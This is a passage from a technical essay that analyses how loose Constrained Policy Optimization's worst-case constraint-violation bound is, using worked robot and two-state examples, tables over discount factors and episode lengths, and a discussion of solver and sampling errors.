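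Because CPO limits only the average KL divergence, a rarely visited state can make ε_C far larger than 14.1. For example, a fork might account for one in 10,000 of the old policy's discounted visits. One branch keeps the robot in the zone permanently, at a future cost of almost 200, and the other keeps it out permanently. The old policy takes the bad branch with probability one in a million, and the new policy always takes it. The two policies agree everywhere else.

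The KL divergence at the fork is log(1,000,000), or 13.8. Weighted by the fork's share of visits, it adds only 0.0014 to the average, so the new policy is well inside a trust region of radius 0.01. The cost surrogate rises by about 200 × 0.0001 × 200 = 4. If the old cost return was 5, the surrogate is 9, and the update also satisfies a cost limit of 10. But ε_C is almost 200, the largest value it can have, and the overshoot term is about 1.1 million.

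In this example the surrogate makes no error, and the true cost return is 9. The robot passes the fork at most once, and nothing before the fork has changed, so the new policy reaches it exactly as often as the old one did.

Gaps between average and maximum divergence also occur in ordinary training runs. *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control* (2019) trained TRPO with an average KL limit of 0.01 and, at each iteration, recorded the largest KL divergence in a held-out set of 2,048 transitions. This value was up to two orders of magnitude above the limit. The sample can easily miss the rarest states, so the true maximum may have been higher. If the KL divergence reaches 1 in some state, the TV distance there can be up to 0.71 by Pinsker's inequality, and ε_C could be as large as 141, which would make the overshoot term 796,000.

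These measurements come from TRPO, but CPO controls the same kind of average. On the humanoid, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* found similar divergences on the training data and on held-out data, and concluded that TRPO enforces its limit on the mean. So the √(2δ) in the violation bound fairly describes what the algorithm controls, but nothing in the algorithm controls ε_C.

Schulman and colleagues reported that policies in their experiments learned about as well with a limit on the average as with a limit on the maximum. But the choice greatly affects the size of a worst-case bound, because a limit on the maximum would cap ε_C at 14.1, while a limit on the average lets it reach 200.

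### The discount factor

The effective horizon affects the bound more than either δ or ε_C does. The table gives the bound at four discount factors, with a KL radius of 0.01 and costs between 0 and 1. The break-even ε_C is the value above which the bound is vacuous even if the cost limit is zero. The last column gives the overshoot when the KL divergence is at most 0.01 in every state and nothing more is known about ε_C.

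| γ | Coefficient of ε_C | Trivial ceiling | Break-even ε_C | Overshoot with KL ≤ 0.01 in every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.7 | 10 | 0.79 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 | 100 | 0.071 | 9,900 |
| 0.995 | 5,629 | 200 | 0.036 | 79,600 |
| 0.999 | 141,000 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 9,990,000 |

The ceiling also rises with the horizon, but this offsets only one of the two horizon factors in the bound. The ratio of the coefficient to the ceiling is √(2δ)·γ/(1−γ), which still grows in proportion to the horizon. At γ = 0.9, the bound can be informative for quite large policy changes, and even the every-state estimate stays below the ceiling if the cost limit is under 1. At the other three discount factors, the every-state estimate is far above the ceiling.

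The two-state robot from the proof shows that the problem itself need not get any harder. Change its γ from 0.9 to 0.995 and leave everything else alone, again setting the limit to the surrogate and the KL radius to the actual average divergence:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| ε_C | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| Surrogate | 2.17 | 47.0 |
| True cost return | 2.13 | 46.0 |
| Violation bound | 3.67 | 763 |
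| Trivial ceiling | 10 | 200 |

ε_C hardly moves, because a visit to the zone affects this robot's future for only a step or two, however far ahead we count. The surrogate overestimates the true cost return by about 1. The bound allows for an underestimate of 716.

Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, described the same problem for rewards. They multiply every return by 1−γ, which turns it into an average per step. As γ approaches 1, the difference between two policies' discounted averages converges to the difference between their long-run averages, which is finite. The advantages also converge if every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. But CPO's lower bound on the difference goes to minus infinity. In these units, the worst-case overshoot at γ = 0.995 is 28·ε_C per step, even though the cost can never exceed 1 per step.

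Dai and Gluzman also point out that TRPO and its variants perform best with discount factors close to 1, where the theory is least informative. They list 0.99 and 0.995 as the values used in several of the best-known experiments.

Some experiments use a cost discount factor of 1. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* proves its violation bound, which has the same coefficient as CPO's, for a cost discount factor below 1, but then trains with a factor of exactly 1 and the usual KL radius of 0.01. The cost returns remain finite because the episodes end, but the coefficient is not finite because its denominator is zero.

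### Short episodes

CPO's own experiments also stop each run after a fixed number of steps. The theorem covers these runs if we add a final state where the robot stays forever and incurs no cost. The violation bound then holds with the same coefficient of 5,629, but the trivial ceiling falls because the robot has less time to accumulate cost.

Achiam and colleagues trained policies for three simulated bodies: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Besides the Circle task, they used Gather, in which the agent collects apples for reward and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up. Each episode starts with eight bombs, so no policy can have a cost return above 8. In the Circle tasks, the cost return of a T-step run is at most (1−γ^T)/(1−γ).

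| Task | Steps per run | Cost limit d | Trivial ceiling | ε_C at which the bound becomes vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 44–56 | 0.007–0.009 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 184 | 0.031 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 199 | 0.034 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.0014 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 8 | 0.0014 |

The fixed run length makes almost no difference for the humanoid, since 1,000 steps is five effective horizons. The bound is much worse for the Gather tasks, whose limits allow roughly one bomb in every ten episodes for the point mass and one in every five for the ant. If the update changes the expected number of future bombs by more than 0.0014 in any one state, the bound does not rule out the agent picking up all eight bombs.

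In every task except Point-Gather, the algorithm constrained a padded cost, which adds to each step's cost a term for the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon. In the Circle tasks this term can be as large as 1, so the padded cost can reach 2 per step. Its ceiling is therefore twice the one in the table, and its bound becomes vacuous a little later. The real cost is never larger than the padded cost and still has the ceiling in the table, so its bound does not become vacuous any later.

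For short runs, most of the excess comes from measuring a short task against a long horizon. The proof lets a displaced robot stay displaced for 200 steps, and Point-Gather lasts for 15. A version of the same argument that counts steps is easy to write down. Treat the time left as part of the state. At step t, the state distributions of the two policies can differ only because of policy changes at earlier steps, and each of these adds at most twice its average TV distance to the total difference. In a run of T steps, a change can affect at most T−1 later ones. Adding up over the run gives an overshoot of at most

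√(2δ)·T(T−1)·ε_C

where δ now limits the average KL divergence over the steps of the run. Proposition 2 has the same shape: with H for the effective horizon, its factor γ/(1−γ)² equals H(H−1), which is 200 × 199 = 39,800 at γ = 0.995. The step count is therefore the better choice for runs shorter than 200 steps, and for Point-Gather the improvement is large. The coefficient falls from 5,629 to 30, and the bound stays informative until ε_C reaches about 0.27. For Point-Circle the coefficient is between about 350 and 590, and the threshold rises to roughly 0.1. For the 500-step and 1,000-step tasks, counting steps makes the bound worse.

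The coefficient of 30 is large compared with the limit of 0.1, even for Point-Gather. To keep the cost return below twice the limit, ε_C would have to be under 0.0034.

CPO nevertheless used the same KL radius for runs of 15 steps as for runs of 1,000. *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments* (2018) criticises TRPO for the same practice. It argues that TRPO's average over states ignores the length of the run, and that the trust region should shrink as the horizon grows because small changes in a policy can add up to drastic changes over a long run. It favours measuring the divergence between whole runs, which is the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. An average of 0.01 per step adds up to about 0.15 over a run of Point-Gather and about 10 over a run of Humanoid-Circle, so by this measure the humanoid's trust region was nearly seventy times as large.

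### The step size that the bound would require

We can also turn the formula round and ask how small the trust region would have to be. Suppose a designer will tolerate an overshoot of 1 and ε_C is 1. At γ = 0.995, √(2δ) must then be at most 1/39,800, which gives

δ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

instead of 0.01. CPO's policies draw each action from a Gaussian distribution, and this gives the two radii a concrete meaning. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2. A radius of 0.01 lets the policy move the mean of a one-dimensional action by 0.14 standard deviations in a single update, while a radius of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ allows one part in 39,800. The robot would need more than 5,600 of the smaller updates, all in the same direction, to cover the distance of one ordinary update.

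That calculation is too pessimistic in holding ε_C at 1, since ε_C would be smaller if the policy barely changed. The every-state estimate accounts for this. Setting δγ/(1−γ)³ equal to 1 gives a radius of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, or a shift of 0.0005 standard deviations, which is 280 times smaller than the shift that CPO allows. The estimate falls below the trivial ceiling only when the radius is less than (1−γ)²/γ, or about 0.000025.

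Achiam and colleagues met the same difficulty from the other side. The first update they wrote down, the one that never breaks the limit, was

maximise E[ A(s,a) ] − α_k·√KL

subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C(s,a) ] + β_k·√KL ≤ d

where KL is the average divergence from the old policy, and the expectations are the same as in the final version. They left α_k and β_k as "appropriate coefficients", but the corollaries determine how large these must be. For the cost constraint, β_k = √2·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)², which is about 56,300·ε_C at γ = 0.995. The objective leaves out one factor of the horizon, so α_k = √2·γ·ε/(1−γ), or about 281·ε, where ε is the counterpart of ε_C for rewards.

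Such coefficients lead to very small updates, as the example of the robot at the edge shows. Suppose that going forward earns r more future reward than turning away, and the update moves a probability of x from turning away to going forward. The edge accounts for 5 per cent of visits, so the predicted gain is 0.05·r·x. The maximum reward advantage, ε, is r·x, and for small shifts the square root of the average KL divergence is about 0.335·x. The penalty is therefore 281 × 0.335·r·x², or about 94·r·x². The gain exceeds the penalty by the most at x = 0.00026, whatever the value of r. An update of that size raises the probability of going forward from 0.3333 to 0.3336, whereas the example update raised it to 0.4.

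This assumes that the algorithm can use the exact ε for each candidate policy. If it has to fix α_k before the search, the penalty can prevent any learning. For small steps, the square root of the KL divergence and the predicted gain both grow in proportion to the step size, so if the penalty grows faster than the gain, the best update is to change nothing. For the robot at the edge, this happens when the assumed ε exceeds about 0.0005·r. The penalty in TRPO's theory is proportional to the KL divergence itself, which grows roughly with the square of a small step, so it still allows a small enough step.

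Achiam and colleagues replaced both penalties with a trust region to allow larger steps. The extra term in Proposition 2 is the cost penalty they removed, evaluated at the boundary of that trust region. With an average KL divergence of 0.01, the term β_k·√KL is 56,300 × 0.1 × ε_C, or about 5,629·ε_C. The bound is so large because the radius is chosen to make learning fast, and the theorem only bounds the worst-case constraint violation at that radius.

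Later algorithms also limit policy divergence separately. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which derives constraint-violation bounds for policies that must withstand disturbances, describes this as standard practice in trust-region methods. It explains that earlier work generally leaves the theoretical constants out of the training objective because they can be large enough to put too much weight on satisfying the constraints and too little on improving the policy.

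## Can a real decision problem reach the bound?

A decision problem with only two states can come arbitrarily close to the version of the bound that uses TV distance (Corollary 2), provided that the policy changes very little, so no proof can lower that bound's constant for all problems. The same problem stays far below the version that uses KL divergence (Proposition 2). At the step sizes used in real training, it stays far below both.

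"Tight" usually has only the weaker sense used in the CPO paper. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it this way for TRPO's bound. Tightness in this sense is enough to guarantee steady improvement. If a lower bound on the improvement is zero at the old policy, its maximum is at least zero, so the policy that attains the maximum is no worse than the old one.

### A state with no way back

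An agent starts in state s0, where it can stay or move to state s1, both at zero cost. In s1 it can choose an action with zero cost or one with a cost of 1, and it stays in s1 either way. The old policy always stays in s0, and would take the zero-cost action if it were in s1. The new policy moves from s0 to s1 with probability η, and in s1 it takes the costly action with probability η.

The old policy never incurs a cost, so its cost return and its expected future cost from every state are zero. Moving to s1 therefore has a cost advantage of zero. In s1 the costly action has a cost advantage of 1, so the average cost advantage there under the new policy is η, which is also ε_C. But the old policy spends all its time in s0, where the average cost advantage is zero, so the surrogate predicts no added cost.

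The true cost return is easy to find. At step t the new policy is still in s0 with probability (1−η)^t, so its discounted share of time there is

(1−γ)·[ 1 + γ(1−η) + γ²(1−η)² + … ] = (1−γ)/(1−γ+γη)

It spends the remaining share, γη/(1−γ+γη), in s1 at an average cost of η per step. Multiplying by the effective horizon gives

J_C(π′) = γη²/[(1−γ)(1−γ+γη)]

The average TV distance between the policies is η, because the old policy visits only s0. Corollary 2 therefore bounds the cost return by 2γη²/(1−γ)². The true cost return divided by this bound is (1−γ)/[2(1−γ+γη)], which approaches ½ as η approaches 0. The table gives the values at γ = 0.995. The last column uses half the range of the averaged advantages in place of ε_C.

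| η | True cost return | Corollary 2 | Corollary 2 with half the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00039 | 0.00080 | 0.00040 |
| 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 1.33 | 7.96 | 3.98 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 796 | 398 |

In this problem, the true cost return divided by ε_C and by the average TV distance approaches γ/(1−γ)² as η shrinks, which is 39,800 at γ = 0.995. At that γ, the agent has about 200 chances to slip into s1, and a slip exposes it to costs for about 200 further steps. Any constant that replaces 2γ/(1−γ)² in Corollary 2 must therefore be at least γ/(1−γ)². So the factor 1/(1−γ)² has to stay in any bound that holds for every problem and uses only ε_C and the average TV distance.

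The costly action doesn't have to be rare, either. The true cost return and the ceiling are both proportional to its probability in s1, so raising that probability to 1 leaves their ratio unchanged. With η = 0.001, the agent's cost return after the update is then 33, while the surrogate predicted zero.

### The remaining factor of two

In this example, the averaged cost advantage is 0 in s0 and η in s1, so half its range is η/2. Replacing ε_C with this value halves the ceiling, and the true cost return fully approaches the new ceiling as η shrinks. The theorem of Metelli and colleagues has this form.

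The refinement already follows from Achiam and colleagues' Theorem 1, which also holds with other functions in place of the old policy's value function, V_C. Adding a constant c to V_C lowers the averaged cost advantage by (1−γ)c in every state and leaves the surrogate unchanged. The best choice of c centres the advantages on zero, so their largest absolute value is half their range.

Using half the range of the advantages does not tighten the bound when they extend equally far on both sides of zero. This happens in a slightly modified version of the example, where staying in s0 costs ½ per step and moving costs nothing, while in s1 the old policy's action costs ½ and the alternative costs 1. The old policy then has the same future cost, 100, in both states at γ = 0.995. The averaged cost advantage is −η/2 in s0 and +η/2 in s1, so ε_C is η/2.

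With η = 0.001, the surrogate is 99.900, the true cost return is 99.933 and the ceiling from Corollary 2 is 99.940. The surrogate's error is 83 per cent of the maximum under the bound, and this share tends to 100 per cent as η shrinks. The factor of 2 in Corollary 2 is therefore also necessary. For a given γ, no smaller constant multiplying ε_C and the average TV distance would be valid for all problems.

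The new policy here is also a mixture of the kind Kakade and Langford studied. It puts weight α = η on a candidate policy that always moves and always takes the higher-cost action in s1. Their bound, applied to costs and with its original denominator 1−γ(1−α), equals the true cost return for every η. This example can stand in for the two-state example they left out.

Metelli and colleagues argue that their bound is tight because it improves on Kakade and Langford's earlier bound, which was already tight. That inference is safe only for small changes. In the first example with η = 0.1, Kakade and Langford's original formula gives a ceiling of 38, while the half-range bound gives 398. The version that Schulman and colleagues quote has a simpler denominator, which raises the ceiling from 38 to 796.

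### Why the KL version stays out of reach

Proposition 2 does not apply to the first example, because the new policy lies outside every trust region, however small η is. The old policy is deterministic and never moves to s1, so KL(new‖old) in s0 contains the term η·log(η/0), which is infinite.

Reversing the divergence makes it finite without making the bound accurate. With η = 0.001, KL(old‖new) is about 0.001, and the ceiling becomes 1.78, against 0.080 from TV distance and a true cost return of 0.033. Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for a shift from 0.500 to 0.501, but for a shift from 0.001 to 0.002 it overstates the TV distance 14 times. This is awkward for anyone hoping to reach Proposition 2 with a chain of this type. The error builds up over a whole horizon only if moves to s1 are rare, and Pinsker's inequality is accurate only if they are common. (Working with KL divergence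 from the start can also give a milder dependence on the horizon, which matters most for language models.)

We can still bring the example inside CPO's trust region by giving the old policy a one-in-a-million chance of moving to s1 at each step, and the same chance of taking the costly action there. The new policy moves with probability 0.001 and always takes the costly action in s1. The average KL divergence is then 0.0087, within the usual radius of 0.01, and the surrogate is 0.04. Under a cost limit of 10, the update permits this policy even though its true cost return is 33, and a reward for the costly action would draw the update towards it.

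The ideal CPO update, computed with exact quantities and the paper's settings, can therefore produce a policy whose cost is more than three times the limit. Proposition 2 allows an overshoot of 5,629 in this case, far above the actual 23. The actual overshoot occurs because the old policy's data contain almost no visits to the state where the new policy incurs the extra cost.

### The same chain in other papers

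Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, published almost the same two-state chain for a related problem. The simulation lemma bounds the error in a single policy's predicted value when the agent's model of the world is slightly wrong, whereas CPO's theorem compares two policies in the same world. If the model's next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most η in TV distance and its rewards are correct, the older form of the lemma allows an error of up to γη/(1−γ)².

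In Lobel and Parr's example, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, but in its model it moves to an absorbing state with zero reward with probability η per step. The error in value is γη/[(1−γ)(1−γ+γη)], which equals the discounted number of steps that our new policy spends in s1. Lobel and Parr also prove that no model error of this size can cause a larger error in value, so their bound is exact for every η.

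The paper's proof tracks the overlap between the two state distributions. At least a fraction 1−η of the overlap remains after each step, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1−η)^t and the TV distance between the distributions is at most 1−(1−η)^t. The older lemma adds η at every step, which gives a bound of tη. After 1/η steps, this bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible TV distance. The older lemma is the linear approximation to the exact bound. It is accurate for small errors but, as the paper puts it, "quite loose" for large discount factors.

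The overlap argument carries over to policies if their TV distance is at most η in *every* state. Together with the range of the averaged advantages it limits the surrogate's error to

(max_s Ā_C(s) − min_s Ā_C(s)) · γη/[(1−γ)(1−γ+γη)]

In the first example, this equals the true cost return for every η. At η = 0.1 it gives 19, while Corollary 2 gives 796. But it reintroduces the maximum over states, which CPO's trust region does not control.

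The correction is small for short runs. Lobel and Parr give a version of their bound for a fixed number of steps. With η = 0.07 and the 15 steps of a Point-Gather run, it allows an error of 5.5, compared with 7.35 from the linear formula.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, also claim that a bound containing 1/(1−γ)² is tight. Their bound limits how much reward an agent loses by using an inaccurate model to choose a policy. Their example is a single choice between two actions with fixed payoffs. They set the payoffs from the value of the bound itself and assume that returns of that size are possible, which at γ = 0.995 restricts the average model error to at most about 0.0013. The example is weaker evidence than Lobel and Parr's chain because it does not derive the payoffs from errors in transition probabilities.

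### What ordinary problems have that the proof ignores

The two-state chain comes close to the bound because it has no features that the proof discards. The robot that moves in and out of the unsafe zone is more typical, since it always leaves at the next step. The table shows the surrogate's error for that robot and the upper bound on it after each inequality in the proof.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.995 |
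|---|---|---|
| Actual error | −0.046 | −1.06 |
| After Hölder's inequality | 0.092 | 2.12 |
| After bounding the inverse matrix | 1.16 | 551 |
| After replacing transitions with actions | 1.16 | 551 |
| After Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities | 1.50 | 716 |

Nearly all the excess at γ = 0.995 comes from the inverse matrix. The proof uses a factor of 200 there, but the true factor for this robot is 0.77.

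Most tasks have some of this *mixing*, meaning that the agent eventually reaches the same states wherever it started. In the first example, suppose the agent can leave s1 with probability 0.1 per step under either policy. With η = 0.001, the true cost return falls from 0.033 to 0.0019, while the ceiling from Corollary 2 stays at 0.080. Dai and Gluzman replace this factor of the horizon with a coefficient that measures mixing, and show that no smaller constant works for that step.

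Hölder's inequality ignores the signs of the advantages. When the old policy is exactly at its cost limit, the surrogate constraint requires the averaged cost advantage to have a mean of zero or less over the states visited. An update that makes some of those states costlier must therefore make others less costly. Suppose half of the new policy's extra visits go to a state with an averaged advantage of +0.2 and half to one with −0.2. Together, these visits add nothing to the cost, but Hölder's inequality counts each at the largest absolute advantage, which is at least 0.2.

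Achiam and colleagues hoped for other treatments of this step. Using half the range is a modest example, which tightens the bound by at most a factor of two. A larger improvement would require knowing which states the new policy visits more often than the old one, and the old policy's data are least informative about the states it seldom reaches.

Replacing transitions with actions adds no slack in the table, because the robot has only one way to enter the zone and one way to stay out. If it had two equivalent ways to stay out, swapping their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 would produce a TV distance of 0.8 without changing the robot's movements. The bound would still grow if a change elsewhere kept ε_C above zero.

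Simulated robots with continuous actions have a subtler version of this problem. Two slightly different torques lead to two slightly different postures. TV distance treats these postures as entirely separate states, although their future costs may be almost identical.

The proof also ignores the cap that Lobel and Parr's argument respects. The summed absolute difference between two state distributions cannot exceed 2. Lemma 3 allows more than that as soon as the average TV distance passes (1−γ)/γ, or about 0.005. At CPO's KL radius of 0.01 it allows 28. Putting 2 back into the first step of the proof gives

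J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + 2ε_C/(1−γ)

which is d + 400·ε_C at γ = 0.995, in place of d + 5,629·ε_C. The capped version is the smaller of the two for every KL radius above about 0.00005. For the robot at the edge of the zone, with ε_C = 0.2 and a limit of 10, the ceiling drops from 1,136 to 90, and to 50 with half the range. Both are below the trivial ceiling of 200, although the true cost return is only 10.16.

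This improvement takes one line, but the capped bound no longer contains the KL radius, so a smaller trust region lowers it only by lowering ε_C. Where a rarely visited fork raises ε_C to almost 200, the bound still permits an overshoot of about 80,000.

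## Where does the running algorithm depart from the theorem?

The program that trains the robot solves a simplified version of the update in Proposition 2, and it works from estimates made with one batch of recorded runs. Corollaries 2 and 3 hold for any two policies, however the algorithm found the new one, so there is still a ceiling for whatever policy comes out:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ L + √(2K)·γ·ε_C/(1−γ)²

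Here L is the true value of the new policy's cost surrogate, and K is its true average KL divergence from the old policy. Proposition 2 assumes that L ≤ d and K ≤ δ, but the running algorithm guarantees neither. If L is 2 above the limit d, the bound rises by 2, and if K is four times the radius δ, the extra term doubles.

Either error can in principle push the cost above the bound in Proposition 2. With γ = 0, the extra term disappears and the surrogate equals the true cost, so any excess in the surrogate over the limit d violates the bound. At γ = 0.995, the bound is vacuous unless ε_C is tiny, so neither error can push the cost above it. The errors still affect how far the cost exceeds d, which matters more to a designer.

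### A linear cost and a quadratic trust region

Searching thousands of network parameters for the exact optimum would be too expensive. Achiam and colleagues therefore replace the reward and cost surrogates with linear approximations around the old parameters, and the KL divergence with its quadratic approximation:

maximise gᵀx

subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0

and ½·xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here x is the change in the parameters, g and b are the gradients of the reward objective and the cost surrogate, and H is the Fisher information matrix. The constant c is J_C(π_k) − d, the old policy's violation, which is negative when the policy is under the limit. With a single constraint, this problem has a closed-form solution where x points along H⁻¹(g − νb) for some multiplier ν ≥ 0. CPO computes ν from scratch at every update, whereas primal-dual methods adjust it gradually.

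The linear cost constraint can admit a policy that the surrogate constraint would exclude. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of going forward, controls the robot at the edge of the zone. The surrogate is 8 at the old policy, and the limit is 10. The linear model allows the log-odds to rise by 0.3, which raises the probability of going forward from 0.333 to 0.403 and the surrogate to 10.09, above the limit. In general, according to *CSPO*, the linear model's error is at most half the squared length of the step times a constant that limits how fast the gradient changes.

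That estimate requires a smooth function. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that the optimisation landscape is often fractal in some problems, so no linear approximation fits it well. This matters less for the surrogate, because it keeps the states and advantages fixed and depends on the parameters only through the action probabilities. Roughness in the true return is part of the error that Proposition 2 already covers.

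The quadratic model affects the other premise, K ≤ δ. H is too large to invert, so CPO uses *conjugate gradients*, an iterative method that approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H. H is also estimated from samples, and Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2020) warn in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization* that an estimate from few samples is unlikely to have full rank. The data then contain no information about how far the policy moves in some directions of parameter space, and the quadratic model gives zero divergence for those directions. CPO's batches of 50,000 to 100,000 steps make this less likely, since its largest policy network has about 9,000 parameters.

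The solution also leaves no slack for such errors. A linear objective reaches its maximum on the boundary of the permitted region, as *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* notes for TRPO. When the cost constraint is active in CPO, the proposed step normally lies on both the edge of the trust region and the cost limit.

### What the line search catches

CPO checks this step with a *backtracking line search*, which tries the full step and then progressively shorter ones until the new policy satisfies both constraints of the ideal update on the recorded data. The check evaluates the actual policy instead of the linear and quadratic models. In the example, it would reject the step to 10.09 and accept a slightly shorter one.

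This prevents errors from the linear model, the quadratic model and conjugate gradients from weakening the cost guarantee. Proposition 2 requires only that the policy satisfy the two constraints, so a shortened or poorly directed step reduces reward without raising the bound on cost.

Shortening the step is a less dependable repair when the old policy already exceeds the cost limit, because the surrogate cost returns to the old policy's cost as the step shrinks. Suppose the old policy's cost is 12, the limit is 10, and the full step brings the surrogate to 10 but leaves the trust region. Halving the step may satisfy the KL limit but leave the surrogate at about 11, and there may be no step length that satisfies both constraints.

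The line search also cannot detect errors in the data, because it tests the new policy on the same batch that produced the step.

### When no step is feasible

Within the trust region, the linear model can lower the cost by at most √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b). If the old policy's violation c is larger than this, the simplified problem has no solution. Achiam and colleagues then ignore the reward and take the largest cost-reducing step that the quadratic model allows:

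θ = θ_k − √(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b))·H⁻¹b

This *recovery step* is equation 14 of the paper, and a line search follows it too. Its direction is a natural choice because the ordinary update approaches it as the set of permitted steps shrinks to nothing. The paper defines the recovery step only for a single constraint, and all its experiments have just one.

Proposition 2 does not cover a recovery step, since its premise that L ≤ d fails by construction. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* gives a weaker bound for an ideal recovery step, in which the new cost is at most the old cost plus the usual extra term. This bound holds because the step minimises the surrogate, which equals the old cost if the policy is unchanged. If the old cost is 40 and the limit is 10, the bound is therefore 40 + 5,629·ε_C. The cost after a recovery step can exceed the bound in Proposition 2, and over a series of recovery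 steps the overshoots could in theory add up.

### Errors in the data

*Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on training language models, splits the error of an estimated surrogate into a part caused by the shift in what the new policy encounters and a part caused by noise in the estimates. CPO's Proposition 2 bounds only the first part, as do the bounds in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*.

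The simplest quantity CPO estimates is the old policy's cost return, which it averages over the runs in a batch. The table gives the number of runs per update if every run reaches its full length, along with λ_C, a setting explained below.

| Task | Steps per update | Runs per update | λ_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50,000 | 770–1,000 | 1 |
| Ant-Circle | 100,000 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
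| Point-Gather | 50,000 | 3,300 | 1 |
| Ant-Gather | 100,000 | 200 | 0.5 |

In Ant-Gather the limit is 0.2 bombs per run. If the ant hits bombs independently at that rate, the average over 200 runs has a standard error of about 0.03, or 16 per cent of the limit. If the estimate is 0.03 too low, the true surrogate can exceed the limit by 0.03 even though every check passes. For the humanoid, the limit is 10, and if the cost return has a standard deviation of 10 between runs, the standard error is 1.4, or 14 per cent of the limit.

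The cost advantages are harder to estimate. CPO trains a second network to predict future cost, V̂(s), and combines its predictions with the recorded costs through *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE):

Â_t = Σ_l (γλ)^l · [C_{t+l} + γ·V̂(s_{t+l+1}) − V̂(s_{t+l})]

With λ = 1, the predictions for later states cancel, and the estimate is the recorded future cost minus V̂(s_t). This cost depends on everything that happened afterwards, so the estimate is very noisy. A smaller λ makes the estimate rely more on the network's predictions. At γ = 0.995, the weights (γλ)^l add up to the equivalent of 200 full-weight steps for λ = 1, about 12 for λ = 0.92 and about 2 for λ = 0.5.

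Achiam and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for rewards and a separate value, λ_C, for costs. In the point-mass tasks, the choice of λ_C made no difference. For the ant and the humanoid, λ_C = 1 produced cost gradients that were much too large, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. After trying 0.5, 0.92 and 1, they chose 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

An overestimated cost gradient makes CPO more cautious below the limit, because it exaggerates how much a step would raise the cost. Above the limit it makes CPO less cautious, because it exaggerates how much a step would lower the cost. Suppose the cost is 13, the limit is 10, and the best step in the trust region would lower the cost by 2. CPO should take a recovery step and reach 11. If the estimated gradient is twice as long as the true one, the linear model predicts that a reduction of 4 is possible. CPO then makes an ordinary update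 with a predicted reduction of 3 and uses the rest of the step to increase reward. The surrogate actually falls by only 1.5, to 11.5. The line search uses the same inflated advantages, so it estimates the surrogate at about 10 and accepts the step.

Noise alone can inflate the gradient this much, because random errors in thousands of components add up to a long vector. Suppose the humanoid's cost advantages were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent from step to step. The true gradient would be zero. But with about 9,000 parameters and 50,000 steps, the linear model would still predict that an update could lower the cost by

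√(2 × 0.01 × 9,000/50,000) × 200 ≈ 12

With λ_C = 1, the noise comes from up to 1,000 steps of recorded costs and could well exceed 1. The point mass runs for at most 65 steps, which may be why changing λ_C made little difference there.

These errors also make violations more likely. When the cost constraint is active, the step moves partly against the estimated cost gradient, which includes noise. Moving against the noise lowers the estimated surrogate cost but not the true surrogate cost, so on average the true value ends up higher than the estimate.

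Lowering λ_C reduces the noise but makes the result depend more on V̂'s accuracy. Achiam extended the reward bound to inaccurate advantages in 2016. Applied to CPO's settings, that extension raises the ceiling by up to √(2δ)/(1−γ), or about 28, when every advantage can be off by as much as 1.

### Would unlimited data restore the guarantee?

In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction "in the infinite sample limit" but in practice tends to oscillate around the cost limit and overshoot it. They attribute this to noisy cost advantages and to the constraint having no influence on an update until the policy is close to the cost limit. They propose C-TRPO, a relative of CPO that builds the constraint into the trust region.

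The claim about infinite samples is false. Unlimited data remove the sampling noise, but the surrogate still uses the states that the old policy visits. The two-state chain inside CPO's trust region is a counterexample, because the update permitted a policy with a cost return of 33 under a limit of 10 even though every quantity was exact. The extra term in Proposition 2 doesn't depend on sample size, so it stays positive however much data the algorithm has. Milosevic and colleagues themselves prove a worst-case violation bound for C-TRPO with a positive extra term of the same kind, and they describe the bound as analogous to CPO's.

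Their claim becomes reasonable if the KL radius also shrinks to zero, because the surrogate's error then vanishes faster than the step. They prove safety during training for their own method in such a limit, where the policy changes continuously. The claim also requires V̂ to become exact with unlimited data, which may be impossible for a network of fixed size.

Limited data make the constraint violation in the counterexample worse. The old policy moves to the costly state with a probability of one in a million per step, so a batch of 50 runs of 1,000 steps has about a 95 per cent chance of containing no visit to it. The estimated KL divergence then leaves out whatever the new policy does there. As a result, the probability of moving there can rise to 0.0016 instead of 0.001. If the new policy always takes the costly action, its true cost return is about 48.

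### Bounds with a sampling term

Queeney and colleagues add sampling error to the reward version of the inequality. They draw an ellipsoid around the estimated gradient that contains the true gradient with probability at least 1−α, and then assume the worst gradient inside it. This subtracts a second penalty from the predicted improvement:

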